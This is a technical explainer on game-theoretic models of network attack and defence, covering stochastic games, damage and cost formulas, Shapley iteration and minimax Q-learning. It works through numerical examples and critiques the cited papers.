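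Another family of models comes from the study of epidemics and has no moves. Machines switch between secure and compromised at rates that depend on how many of their neighbours are in each state. *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2015) uses such rates to model two competing kinds of program, one that spreads from compromised machines and one that the defender releases to spread from secure machines and clean up compromised ones.

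Their model starts as a random process over every combination of secure and compromised machines, which they could not solve. They replaced it with a mean-field approximation, which follows each machine's probability of being secure and treats its neighbours as if they always behaved according to their averages. If B is that probability for one machine and b is the average of B over its neighbours, then

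dB/dt = f(b) − B

The function f describes how strong the defender's program is when a share b of the neighbours is secure. In the simplest version, f is 1 when b is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. If b starts above the threshold for every machine, the whole network becomes secure, and if it starts below for every machine, the whole network becomes compromised. Xu and colleagues checked this by simulating the original random process on networks of 2,000 machines with a threshold of one third. When 40% of the machines were secure at the start, all ended up secure, and when 20% were, all ended up compromised.

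They also give a condition for ordinary defence, where each machine has antivirus software but nothing spreads on the defender's side. An infection dies out if λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, is less than the chance of curing a compromised machine in one step divided by the chance that it infects a given neighbour. λ is roughly the average number of connections per machine. If every machine has ten connections, λ is 10, and an infection that passes along each connection with probability 0.02 dies out if the defender cures more than 20% of compromised machines per step. A three-node game has no comparably simple formula.

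In most of the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the approximation overestimated the threshold when the calculated value was below one half and underestimated it when the value was above one half. Underestimating is the dangerous error, because a defender who relies on the calculation may start with too few secure machines and lose them all. The errors were smaller when machines had more connections, so the approximation is least reliable for a sparse network like the small office.

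Part of the problem is that neighbouring machines tend to be infected together. Suppose that a clean machine has two neighbours that are either both infected or both clean, with equal probability, and that each infected neighbour passes the threat on half the time. The true probability of infection is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Treating the neighbours as independent gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. *Epidemic Processes over Time-Varying Networks* (2016) notes that in a standard infection model this approximation always overestimates infection, so it errs on the side of caution. In the model of Xu and colleagues, however, it makes the network look safer than it is when the defender's program is the stronger one.

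The approximation makes it practical to model larger networks. *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (2024) explains that the exact calculation needs almost as many equations as there are states, so 20 machines that are each secure or compromised need over a million equations, while the approximation needs 20. But in the model of Xu and colleagues, neither side can respond to the other. Strategy affects only the starting state, in which one side may already hold the best-connected machines.

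### When the past still matters

Stochastic games make the Markov assumption, that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the two players' moves. This is often unrealistic in the three-node game. Suppose the attacker compromises node 3, copies its passwords, and then loses access when the defender restores the network. The game returns to its starting state, so an attack on an undefended node 2 again succeeds with probability 0.46, even though the attacker still has the passwords. The attacker also learns nothing from failed attacks, so a tenth attempt on the same node has the same chance of success as the first if nothing else has changed.

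*All Infections are Not Created Equal* (2021) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, in which a newly infected machine downloads a malicious program, contacts the attacker's server, downloads further programs with instructions, and then attacks. Because downloads occur at two stages, seeing only the latest download isn't enough to tell whether an attack comes next. The paper therefore uses a higher-order Markov chain, in which the odds of the next event depend on the last few events. With ten kinds of event and a memory of three, there are 1,000 possible sequences, and data on many of them will be scarce. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this scarcity with a variable-length memory. Its model is trained on documented attacks and predicts the next technique from the longest recent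 sequence for which there is enough data.

In a game, the usual remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, do this for an attacker who learns about a server by probing it. After ρ earlier probes, the next one takes control of the server with probability

1 − e^(−α(ρ + 1))

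With α = 0.05, the first probe succeeds about 5% of the time and the tenth about 39%. The defender can reimage the server (reinstall it from a clean copy), which wipes out the attacker's progress and resets ρ to zero but takes the server offline for seven steps. Since ρ is part of the state, the Markov assumption holds again.

Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, start from the same formula and say that each probe makes later ones more likely to succeed. They then contradict this by assuming that earlier failures have no effect, so their model needs only two states, one where the defender controls the system and one where the attacker does. This simplification helps them prove that the defender should reimage once the suspicion of a compromise passes a certain level, but it also makes compromise look less likely. With α at 0.05, ten probes in a row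 without reimaging have a 94% chance of taking control of the server if the attacker learns from them and a 39% chance if not. A defender who relied on the two-state version would probably reimage too rarely.

The defender can also learn from the attacker's moves. In Valizadeh and van Dijk's game, the state records how many times the attacker has advanced and how many attack moves have been observed. Each move advances the attacker with probability (1 − f)p, where p is the chance that the move would succeed without a defender and f is the chance that the defender blocks it. The value of f rises with the number of moves observed. If p is 0.3 and f levels off at 0.9, the attacker then still advances on 3% of moves and needs about 333 moves on average to advance ten times. Valizadeh and van Dijk prove that whenever f levels off below 1, an attacker with enough time almost certainly reaches the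 goal. If f approaches 1 fast enough, the attacker's chance of reaching a distant goal becomes negligible. The state must include the number of moves observed to represent the difference between these two cases.

Each fact added to the state makes the game larger. Hsain and Almuhammadi allow their attacker to use the destroy move only twice, so the state has to include a count of its uses. This count has four possible values, including one for breaking the limit, so it multiplies the number of states by four. Together with whose turn it is and whether the defender has met the safety requirements, it increases a five-machine network from 3,125 combinations of conditions to 150,000 states. Eghtesad and colleagues model ten servers, and recording between 0 and 20 probes on each would multiply the number of states by 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion.

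A third condition for each node would be enough to model the stolen passwords. In this condition, the node is healthy but the attacker knows its passwords. The three-node game would then have 27 states instead of eight, and a network of 20 machines would have about 3.5 billion instead of one million. The defender would also have a reason to change the passwords after restoring the network, whereas changing them would be pointless in the eight-state game.

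## How is the damage of a single step calculated?

In the three-node game, Nguyen and colleagues multiply an attack's success probability, p, by the value of the node under attack, x:

r(s, a, d) = p × x

The value takes some calculation, because a node can matter for what it contributes to other nodes.

### A node's own value and its effective value

In a mobile phone network, one controller manages several radio stations, so a controller failure disables all of them, while a station failure only affects people near that station. Nguyen and colleagues therefore credit part of each node's value to the nodes it depends on. A station might keep 70% of its value and pass 30% to the controller. A node's effective value is the share it keeps plus the shares it receives from other nodes.

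The three nodes' own values are 10, 10 and 20. The influence matrix lists the share of each value that goes to each node.

| Credited to | Share of node 1's 10 | Share of node 2's 10 | Share of node 3's 20 | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 |
| Node 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 + 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Node 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 |

The shares in each column add up to 1, so the network's total value stays at 40. Multiplying the effective values by the success probabilities gives the one-step damage while all three nodes are healthy.

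| Node attacked | Damage if undefended | Damage if defended |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.40 × 11 = 4.40 | 0.20 × 11 = 2.20 |
| Node 2 | 0.46 × 7 = 3.22 | 0.26 × 7 = 1.82 |
| Node 3 | 0.43 × 22 = 9.46 | 0.23 × 22 = 5.06 |

Without the influence matrix, an undefended node 2 would be a better target than an undefended node 1 (4.6 points against 4.0). The matrix reverses that order because node 2 depends on the other two nodes. Node 3 is the best target even when the defender guards it. If the game ended after this step, the attacker would always strike node 3 and the defender would always guard it, so any reason to attack node 1 must come from later steps.

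The effective values change as nodes fall. If node 1 falls, the damage is 11, and node 3's effective value drops from 22 to 21 because node 3 no longer has node 1 to support. That lost point does not count as damage, so the total damage from losing all three nodes depends on the order in which they fall. The total is 22 + 11 + 7 = 40 in the order 3, 1, 2 and 7 + 9 + 20 = 36 in the order 2, 1, 3. The attacker does the most damage by taking supporting nodes before the nodes they support.

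This way of counting can understate a loss. When a radio station fails, its customers lose their whole service, but the game counts only 70% of the station's value as lost. When the controller fails, none of the stations work, but the game counts only 30% of each station's value as lost. Nguyen and colleagues justify leaving out the other 70% by pointing out that a station could be useful again if it connected to another controller.

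Even an accurate node value doesn't reflect how long the damage lasts. Nguyen and colleagues count a node's value once, when the attacker compromises it, so a node that stays compromised for ten steps adds no more damage than one that the defender restores immediately. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) counts damage of sᵖ at every step until the defender responds, where s is the number of compromised servers and p sets how steeply the damage rises with s. With p = 2, an intruder on three servers does 9 points of damage per step, or 90 over ten steps. Counting damage at every step suits an attack that keeps a service down, while counting it once suits the theft of a file, which the thief needs to copy only once.

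Damage can also spread to machines that the attacker never touched. In a power grid, one failure can overload other parts of the system or disable something that depends on the failed part. A doctoral thesis by He analyses both kinds of cascade and includes them in the payoffs of a stochastic game for smart grids.

### Threats that spread along links

Another group of models gives the links between machines their own value. These models aim to produce a single number for how much danger a network is in, which their developers call its security situation. In *A Markov Game Theory-Based Risk Assessment Model for Network Information System*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2008) counted future risks towards the present one, giving less weight to more distant ones. Their software also generated a list of recommended repairs. The same four researchers followed this with *Network Security Situation Awareness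 Approach Based on Markov Game Model* (2011).

In *Network Security Situation Assessment Approach Based on Attack-Defense Stochastic Game Model*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2018) cite the 2011 paper. They combine data from many sensors into a list of assets, threats and vulnerabilities, then build a separate propagation network for each threat. They report that, on one test network, their assessment was more precise and the recommended measures kept threats from spreading.

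Guo and colleagues use a game with the same abbreviated name, ADSGM, and set out its payoffs in detail. As the threat spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the defender repairs nodes or cuts edges. The damage from an attack on asset i is the damage to the asset plus the damage to its links:

- asset damage = (V · W) × pₜ × pᵥ
- damage to each link = Vₑ × Δρ × pₑ

V rates how much the asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. W rates how badly the vulnerability would harm each of them, on a five-level scale. Multiplying the matching ratings and adding the results gives V · W. If an asset has several vulnerabilities, only the most damaging one counts. Guo and colleagues leave some symbols undefined, but pₜ is presumably the chance that the threat arises and pᵥ the chance that the exploit works. For a link, Vₑ is presumably its value, Δρ the change in its performance and pₑ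 the chance that the threat damages it.

Suppose a database server has ratings of 5, 4 and 3, and its vulnerability has ratings of 4, 3 and 1. V · W is 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 35. If the attacker is already inside the network and the exploit works with probability 0.6, the asset damage is 0.6 × 35 = 21. A link with a value of 4 that loses half its performance with probability 0.6 adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, for a total of 22.2. If the attacker's effort and risk amount to 5 points, the attacker's net gain is 17.2.

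The formula for the defender's cost measures lost service:

service cost = θₙ × availability × Vᵣ + θₑ × Vₑ × ρₑ

θₙ and θₑ are the shares of service that the measure takes away from the node and the edge. Vᵣ is the importance of the machine's current operation, and ρₑ appears to be how heavily the edge is used. If repairing the database server halves its service and Vᵣ is 4, the loss is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 points. Cutting the half-used link gives a loss of 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. The analyst can compare these losses with the 22.2 points of damage, although the formula has no term for staff time.

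Guo and colleagues' payoff matrix contains errors. When the defender protects the node under attack, both players receive the defence cost minus the attack cost, so the defender would gain by choosing a more expensive measure. When the defender protects a different node, the defender's payoff includes the damage to the protected node instead of the attacked one, and it applies the discount factor to damage in the present step. The definitions in the paper's text suggest the following payoffs, where S is the damage, A the attack cost and D the defence cost.

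| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects the target | −A | −D |
| Defender protects something else | S − A | −S − D |

In the example, repairing the database server in time gives the attacker −5 and the defender −6. If the defender instead cuts an unrelated link at a cost of 2, the attacker gets 17.2 and the defender −24.2. In both cases the payoffs don't add up to zero, which fits what Guo and colleagues state, that their game is not zero-sum.

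### Damage from later steps of spread

To include later damage, Guo and colleagues add the discounted average value of the next state to each player's present payoff:

total = r + δ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′)

Here δ is the discount factor and v(s′) is what the player can expect from the next state onwards. The method follows the threat's spread for two to five steps. It solves the last step first, then works back to the present, using each result to solve the step before it.

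Stopping after only a few steps can leave out much of the damage. Suppose that a threat does 10 points of damage at every step and the discount factor δ is 0.8. The total is 18 points after two steps and 33.6 after five, compared with 50 if the threat continues forever. If δ is 0.5, five steps account for 19.4 of the 20 points, so a short horizon is safe only when the analyst gives the future little weight.

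For a network that faces several threats, Guo and colleagues combine the values v₁, v₂ and so on with a logarithm:

overall value = log_c (c^v₁ + c^v₂ + …)

With a base c of 2, threats of 10 and 4 points combine to about 10.02, and two threats of 10 points combine to 11. The result is close to the score of the worst single threat, and adding many small threats hardly changes it. With a base of 1.1, however, two threats of 10 points combine to 17.3. Guo and colleagues don't give the base they used, so their overall values are hard to interpret.

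Their experiment provides no evidence that the damage estimates are accurate. They claim better prediction in the abstract and mention comparative experiments in the conclusion, but the results section has no description of a test network, no named competing method and no accuracy figure. It consists of five short tables with unclear labels. In one of them, "thread propagation", presumably a misprint for threat propagation, rises from 5.67 to 113.01 in steps of exactly 17.89. Measurements of a random process would hardly be so regular. The paper's title mentions deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate how good each move is, but the assessment algorithm doesn't use it.

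He, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *A Novel Approach for Security Situational Awareness in the Internet of Things*, apply a similar game to a smart home and let the defender remove a device as well as fix it or cut a path. Their payoffs also add up damage to nodes and paths, and they recognise that every defence affects the network's performance. But their formula for the overall value adds the attacker's reward to the defender's, so the damage, which is added in one and subtracted in the other, cancels out. In another formula, both players maximise the same quantity, although they write that the defender wants to limit the damage.

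In an example from He and colleagues, the attacker wants to reach a smart lock through either the television or a tablet. Attacking through the television is faster but does less damage. They conclude that the attacker will probably choose the television and that the defender should protect it first. This conclusion depends on how much the attacker values speed, which the damage ratings alone do not show.

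### What an attack costs the attacker

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their success probabilities already account for costs, because an attacker will pass over a valuable but well-protected node for an easier one. But a low chance of success differs from a cost, because a failed attack in their game is no riskier than doing nothing, so the attacker may as well keep trying. If each attempt cost 5 points, an attacker with time for only one step would no longer attack an undefended node 1, where the expected gain is 4.4.

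*Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory* includes the risk of exposure as a cost. The attacker's payoff is

(L − R) × V − exposure cost

where L is the loss from the attack, R is how much of it the defence can recover and V is the value of the asset. In the paper's example, an attack on a key asset with L = 100, R = 0 and V = 10 has an exposure cost of 100, so it brings the attacker 900 points. The defender then adds a decoy that the attacker can't tell apart from the real asset. An attack on the decoy brings −100, and the average of the two outcomes is 400. (Several other sums in the example don't add up.)

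The paper treats this game as zero-sum, so the defender's expected loss is also 400. But the defender loses 1,000 points if the attack hits the real asset and nothing if it hits the decoy, an average of 500. The 100-point difference is the attacker's penalty for being exposed, which the zero-sum assumption counts as a gain for the defender. That would make sense only if exposing the attacker were worth exactly 100 points to the defender.

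### How a defence cost changes the best move

Suppose guarding node 3 in the three-node game takes some of its services away from users, which adds 5 points per step to the defender's loss. The next table shows the defender's loss in the first step, ignoring later steps.

| Attack on | Guard node 3 at no cost | Guard node 3 at a cost of 5 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 4.40 | 9.40 | 4.40 |
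| Node 2 | 3.22 | 8.22 | 3.22 |
| Node 3 | **5.06** | **10.06** | **9.46** |

The attacker does best by striking node 3 in every column. If guarding is free, the defender guards node 3 and expects to lose 5.06 points instead of 9.46. With the service cost, guarding leads to a loss of 10.06, so the defender should do nothing. Guarding is worthwhile in this step only if the service cost is below 9.46 − 5.06 = 4.40 points. In the full game the limit is somewhat higher, because a failed attack can also end the intrusion.

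### When a zero-sum game is good enough

An intruder doesn't usually gain from users' lost service, but counting that loss as the attacker's gain doesn't change the equilibrium strategies in a one-step game. The 5 points in the table apply whichever node the attacker strikes, so they don't make one target more attractive than another. For the same reason, a cost that depends only on the attacker's move doesn't affect which defence is best against a given attack.

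The value of the game changes if the attacker gains nothing from the defender's costs. In the single round of the cloud game by Chowdhary and colleagues, the expected loss of 2.35 points consists entirely of the detectors' running costs, so such an attacker has an expected gain of zero. This attacker still does nothing 73% of the time in equilibrium, so that share doesn't depend on the attacker gaining from the defender's costs.

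Over several steps, treating lost service as the attacker's gain can also change the strategies. Suppose an intruder can move either to a file server and steal data, in which case the defender loses 4 points, or to a mail server with nothing worth stealing. If the intruder reaches the mail server, the defender has to turn off email and loses 6 points. In a zero-sum game the attacker chooses the mail server because the defender loses more there. An extortionist might well do the same, but a thief would choose the file server.

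The two sides can also value the same target differently. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that if the defender's loss is always the same multiple λ of the attacker's gain, the game has the same solution as a zero-sum game. If the attacker's expected gain is v, the defender's expected loss is λv. For example, if a company always loses 5 points for every point a data thief gains, it can solve the zero-sum game and multiply the result by 5 to find its expected loss. An attack cost breaks this fixed ratio, even if it is the same for every target, because the attacker can always avoid it by doing nothing.

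Without a fixed ratio, knowing what the attacker wants can greatly help the defender. Suppose the defender can guard one of two servers, and an attack on a guarded server fails.

| Unguarded target | Attacker gains | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 6 | 3 |
| Control server | 1 | 12 |

A defender who solves the zero-sum game for the losses in the last column guards the control server 80% of the time. The expected loss is then 2.4 points whichever server the attacker strikes. But if the attacker has the gains in the table and can see how often the defender guards each server, the defender can do better by guarding the database 85% of the time. Attacking the database then earns the attacker an average of 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.85 from the control server, so the attacker chooses the database and the defender's expected loss is only 0.45 points.

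*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection* proves in general that a defender who commits to a mixed strategy first never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the attacker sees the probabilities and responds optimally. But the assumption about the attacker's motives is risky. If the attacker is a saboteur who strikes the control server, the expected loss under the 85% strategy is 12 × 0.85 = 10.2 points. The zero-sum strategy limits the expected loss to 2.4 points against any attacker.

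A zero-sum game is therefore reasonable when the attacker wants to cause damage, or when the defender doesn't know the attacker's motives and wants a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the payoffs are the defender's actual losses, including lost service. It fails in the decoy example because the game subtracts the attacker's exposure cost and gives a loss of 400 instead of 500. When the defender has good information about the attacker's aims and costs, the defender can make better use of it in a game with separate payoffs. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) uses separate payoffs, which include the attacker's cost for each exploit and the defender's cost for placing a decoy on an edge.

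The danger is harder to describe with a single number when the attacker and defender have separate payoffs. Li and colleagues subtract the defender's equilibrium payoff from the attacker's. In their example, the attacker's is 4 and the defender's is 3, so the network's security situation has a value of 1. But adding 5 points to all the defender's payoffs would lower this value to −4 without changing either player's best moves. The number therefore means little unless the analyst measures both players' payoffs on the same scale and from the same starting point.

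Li and colleagues tested their values by running scripted attacks on a small network for 48 hours and asking six experts to rate the danger every two hours. The calculated values differed from the experts' average by a mean of 6.3 points, with readings between 12 and 90. After Li and colleagues adjusted the payoffs, the mean difference in another 48-hour run was 1.9 points. An analyst can evidently tune the payoffs to match expert judgement, but the researchers did not compare either the calculated values or the experts' ratings with the damage the attacks caused.

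## How are the players' best strategies computed?

A move's value to the attacker is the damage it does immediately plus the damage still to come from the next state. That later damage depends on how both players will act in the next state, and therefore on the states after it. Shapley's iteration handles this circularity by starting with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly correcting it.

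### Shapley's iteration

For a zero-sum game, the procedure has four steps:

1. Guess a value v(s) for every state s. The guesses can all be zero.
2. For every state, make a table with a row for each of the attacker's moves and a column for each of the defender's. Each entry is the one-step damage plus the discounted average guess for the next state, r(s, a, d) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′).
3. Find the value of each table as if it were a one-step game. These values are the new guesses.
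4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses barely change.

The mixed strategies that solve the last tables are close to optimal for the whole game. If the game has a chance of ending at every step instead of a discount factor γ, the formula does not include γ, because the probabilities of the next states already add up to less than 1.

Step 3 takes only simple algebra when each player has two moves. For larger tables it is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which no unknowns multiply each other. The unknowns are the probability of each of the defender's moves and a ceiling on the expected damage. The program makes the ceiling as low as possible while keeping the expected damage from each of the attacker's moves at or below it.

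### A host with two servers behind it

Suppose an attacker controls host A, which has edges to server B, worth 10 points, and server C, worth 20. At each step the attacker tries one server, and the defender blocks one edge for that step only. An attempt along the open edge succeeds with probability 0.5 and ends the game. Otherwise the attempt fails, and the players face the same choice at the next step. The discount factor is 0.8.

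There is only one state in which the players have anything to decide, so there is only one number to guess, v.

| | Defender blocks A–B | Defender blocks A–C |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries B | 0.8v | 5 + 0.4v |
| Attacker tries C | 10 + 0.4v | 0.8v |

If the attacker tries B while the defender blocks A–C, the attack does 10 points of damage half the time. The other half of the time the game continues, which is worth 0.8v, so the average is 5 + 0.4v. A blocked attempt always leads to another step, so it is worth 0.8v.

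Neither player has a single best move in this table. Its value is

(b × c − x²) / (b + c − 2x)

where b and c are the entries for unblocked attempts on B and C, and x is the entry for a blocked attempt. With v at 0, this is 50/15 = 3.33. Putting 3.33 back into the table makes b 6.33, c 11.33 and x 2.67, and the value rises to 64.67/12.33 = 5.24. Further rounds bring it steadily closer to 7.62.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | Limit |
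|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3.33 | 5.24 | 6.32 | 6.91 | 7.24 | 7.61 | 7.62 |
| Defender blocks A–C | 67% | 70% | 73% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 78% |

Because the first guess was zero, the value after each round is also the expected damage in a game of that many steps. An attacker with time for one attempt can expect 3.33 points, and one with time for two can expect 5.24.

### Why there is only one answer

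Suppose two analysts start from guesses that differ by at most 10 points in any state. Averaging over the next states cannot widen the largest gap, and multiplying by the discount factor of 0.8 shrinks it, so the entries in their tables differ by at most 8 points. The values of the tables also differ by at most 8 points, because a defence that keeps the damage below some ceiling in one table keeps it below that ceiling plus 8 in the other. The gap is at most 6.4 points after two rounds and about 1.1 after ten, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so both analysts approach the same values wherever they started.

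A procedure is a contraction if it always brings any two different sets of guessed values closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Soleymani and Farina (2026) explain in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction leaves exactly one set of values unchanged. There cannot be two such sets, because a round of the procedure would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

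An analyst can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. If the last round changed no value by more than some amount, the next round can change any value by at most 0.8 times that amount, the one after by at most 0.64 times, and so on, for a total of at most four times that amount. In round 5 the value rose by about 0.33, so the remaining error could not exceed 1.3, and it was actually 0.38. The bound is loose here because a successful attack ends the game, so much of the error in the guess about the future does not carry over. The error falls below 0.01 after 11 rounds, while the discount factor alone guarantees this only after 30.

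### Why the attacker prefers the less valuable server

At the solution, the defender blocks A–C about 78% of the time, and the attacker tries B about 78% of the time, although B is worth half as much as C. Because the edge to B is usually open, an attempt on B succeeds with probability 0.39, compared with 0.11 for an attempt on C. B's better odds exactly offset its lower value, so both attempts have the same expected total of 7.62 points. If the attacker tried C more often, the defender would do better by always blocking A–C, and every attempt on C would fail.

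The best strategies also depend on what the players can gain in later rounds. A success ends the game, so an attacker who takes a server gives up the chance to try again, which is worth 0.8 × 7.62 = 6.10 points. Taking B, worth 10 points, gains 3.90 points over waiting, while taking C, worth 20, gains 13.90. The defender divides the blocking in proportion to these gains, with 78% for C and 22% for B. Dividing it in proportion to the servers' values would give 67% and 33%.

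The game continues until one server falls, and with these strategies that server is B about 93% of the time. The defender gains by delaying the loss and steering the attacker towards the less valuable server.

Other defences do noticeably worse against an attacker who works out the best reply to them:

| Defender blocks A–C | Attacker's best reply | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | always try C | 12.50 |
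| 67% of the time | always try C | 10.00 |
| 78% of the time | either server | 7.62 |
| Always | always try B | 8.33 |

The 67% in the second row is correct for a single step, but a defender who repeats it loses more than one who always blocks A–C. Solving each step separately can therefore be worse than following a simple fixed rule.

Strategy iteration, a faster method, also relies on calculating the attacker's best reply. The analyst fixes the defender's current mix, calculates how much damage the best reply does over the whole game, and uses that figure as v in the next table. Starting from the one-step mix of 67%, the figures are 10, 7.89, 7.65 and 7.62, whereas four rounds of Shapley's iteration reach only 6.91. The defender can also guarantee that expected damage won't exceed a round's figure by keeping to that round's mix. But each round takes more work, because once the defender's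 strategy is fixed, the analyst must solve a Markov decision process to find the attacker's best reply.

### The three-node game

Nguyen and colleagues used Shapley's iteration on their game of three interdependent nodes. In each round they solved a table for each of the eight states, and the values settled to an accuracy of 10⁻⁴ after 56 rounds. Because the game has a chance of at least 0.135 of ending at each step, this accuracy is guaranteed after about 85 rounds.

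| Compromised | Value | Attacker strikes | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.61 | node 1 61%, node 3 39% | node 1 7%, node 3 93% |
| Node 1 | 17.97 | node 2 66%, node 3 34% | node 2 3%, node 3 97% |
| Node 2 | 17.96 | node 1 64%, node 3 36% | node 1 9%, node 3 91% |
| Node 3 | 15.83 | node 1 38%, node 2 62% | node 1 66%, node 2 34% |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | 15.32 | node 3 | node 3 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 | 13.03 | node 2 | node 2 |
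| Nodes 2 and 3 | 12.34 | node 1 | node 1 |
| All | 7.84 | no useful move | no useful move |

As in the two-server game, the defender mostly guards the more valuable of two targets, and the attacker mostly strikes the less valuable one. When all three nodes are safe, the defender mostly guards node 3, whose effective value is 22, and the attacker mostly strikes node 1, which is worth 11. The same pattern holds in the other three states where the players randomise.

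If the game ended after one step, however, the attacker would always strike node 3 and the defender would always guard it. Later steps make node 1 the better target while the defender guards node 3. Adding the expected damage from later steps gives this table for the state in which all nodes are safe, leaving out the moves that neither player uses:

| | Defender guards node 1 | Defender guards node 3 |
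|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes node 1 | 16.77 | 19.82 |
| Attacker strikes node 3 | 24.09 | 19.27 |

An attack on an unguarded node 1 is more likely to succeed, and a failed attack can end the intrusion. After taking node 1, the attacker can also still attack node 3. The value of the next state is 17.97 if node 1 falls and 15.83 if node 3 falls.

Looking ahead therefore has opposite effects in the two games. In the two-server game, a success ends the attack, so the attacker gives up more by settling for the lesser target, and the defender's attention to the more valuable server rises from 67% to 78%. In the three-node game, the attacker can continue after a success, so a lesser target becomes more useful as a first step, and the defender's attention to node 3 falls from 100% to 93%.

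The attacker's chance of taking a guarded node also makes randomising less important in the three-node game. A defender who always guarded node 3 while all the nodes were safe would expect to lose about 20.1 points instead of 19.6. Nguyen and colleagues suggest also reading the probabilities as shares of resources, so that node 3 would get 93% of the monitoring effort. That is reasonable if the effort consists of shifts that the attacker cannot predict, but the game does not define how well a node resists attack when the defender constantly guards it with only part of the effort.

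The published values don't quite match the game the paper describes. In the text, when a node falls, the remaining nodes lose the value it contributed to them, but the printed numbers fit a rule under which they keep their full values. Solving the game with the rule in the text lowers its value at the start from 19.6 to about 18.8. The opening strategies hardly change, with the attacker now choosing node 1 with probability 62% and the defender choosing node 3 with probability 94%. After node 1 has fallen, though, both players would always choose node 3.

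### Games in which the payoffs don't mirror each other

Shapley's iteration can replace each state with a single number because all equilibria of a zero-sum table have the same value. A general-sum table can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as in the following ransom negotiation. An attacker who has locked a server demands either 10 points or 4. At the same time, the defender's board sets the most it will pay, also 10 or 4. If the demand exceeds the limit, there is no deal, and the defender loses 12 points by rebuilding the server. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff and then the defender's.

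| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 10 | 10, −10 | 0, −12 |
| Demand 4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

A demand of 10 with a limit of 10 is an equilibrium, because the defender would lose 12 by refusing and the attacker would get less by asking for less. A demand of 4 with a limit of 4 is also an equilibrium. The defender loses 10 points in the first and 4 in the second, and the table does not determine which one the players will reach. If the defender sets a limit of 4 and the attacker demands 10, each is following a strategy from one of the equilibria, but the result is the worst outcome for both. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, any optimal strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the attacker.

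The ambiguity also affects earlier states. If reaching the server takes the attacker 5 points of effort, the attack is worthwhile if the ransom will be 10 but not if it will be 4. An analyst running the iteration must choose an equilibrium in every table, and the guesses may never settle if that choice changes between rounds. Every discounted game with finitely many states and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium, and Lye and Wing's nonlinear program can find one directly, but that doesn't remove the ambiguity.

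Letting the players learn by experience doesn't reliably solve this problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that no "uncoupled" learning procedure, in which each player adjusts without knowing the other's payoffs, can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Common learning methods reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a defender can hardly base a plan on because the defender's and intruder's choices may be linked, as if both were following a shared signal.

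### Learning when the transition rule is unknown

Shapley's iteration needs the probability of every next state, which a defender often doesn't have. Minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman proposed in 1994, estimates the entries of the tables from experience instead. For every state and pair of moves it keeps a number, Q(s, a, d). After each step, the learner observes the damage r and the next state s′, then updates the entry for the moves just played:

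new Q(s, a, d) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a, d) + α × [r + γ × value of the table at s′]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. If a learner in the two-server game starts with a table of zeros and uses an α of 0.1, its first few updates might go as follows. In the first game, the attacker takes C while the defender is blocking A–B, so the entry for that pair of actions becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2. In the second game, the attacker takes B while the defender is blocking A–C, and the entry for that pair becomes 1. The table's value is now 2/3. If the defender then blocks an attempt on C, there is no damage, but the game continues, so that entry rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.05. After many games, the entries settle near 6.10 for a blocked attempt, 8.05 for an open attempt on B and 13.05 for one on C, which give the table a value of 7.62. The learner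 does not need to know that the success probability is 0.5 to reach these estimates.

Ordinary Q-learning, which is designed for a single decision-maker, uses the best entry in the next state's table instead of the value of the table. A defender trained with ordinary Q-learning learns the best reply to the attacker's habits during training and can lose heavily when those habits change. Minimax Q-learning is meant to find the strategy with the best guaranteed result, even if the attacker plays badly in training.

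The estimates converge only if the players keep trying every pair of moves in every state while α gradually shrinks. In the three-node game, an attacker at equilibrium never strikes node 2 while all the nodes are safe, so the learner would need deliberate experiments to find out what such a strike does. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 attempts, so covering all 128 combinations of states and moves would take about 320,000 steps. No defender can let real intruders make that many attempts, so training must happen in a simulator, and the learned strategy depends on how realistic the simulator is. The learner must also see the true state and the attacker's move after each step.

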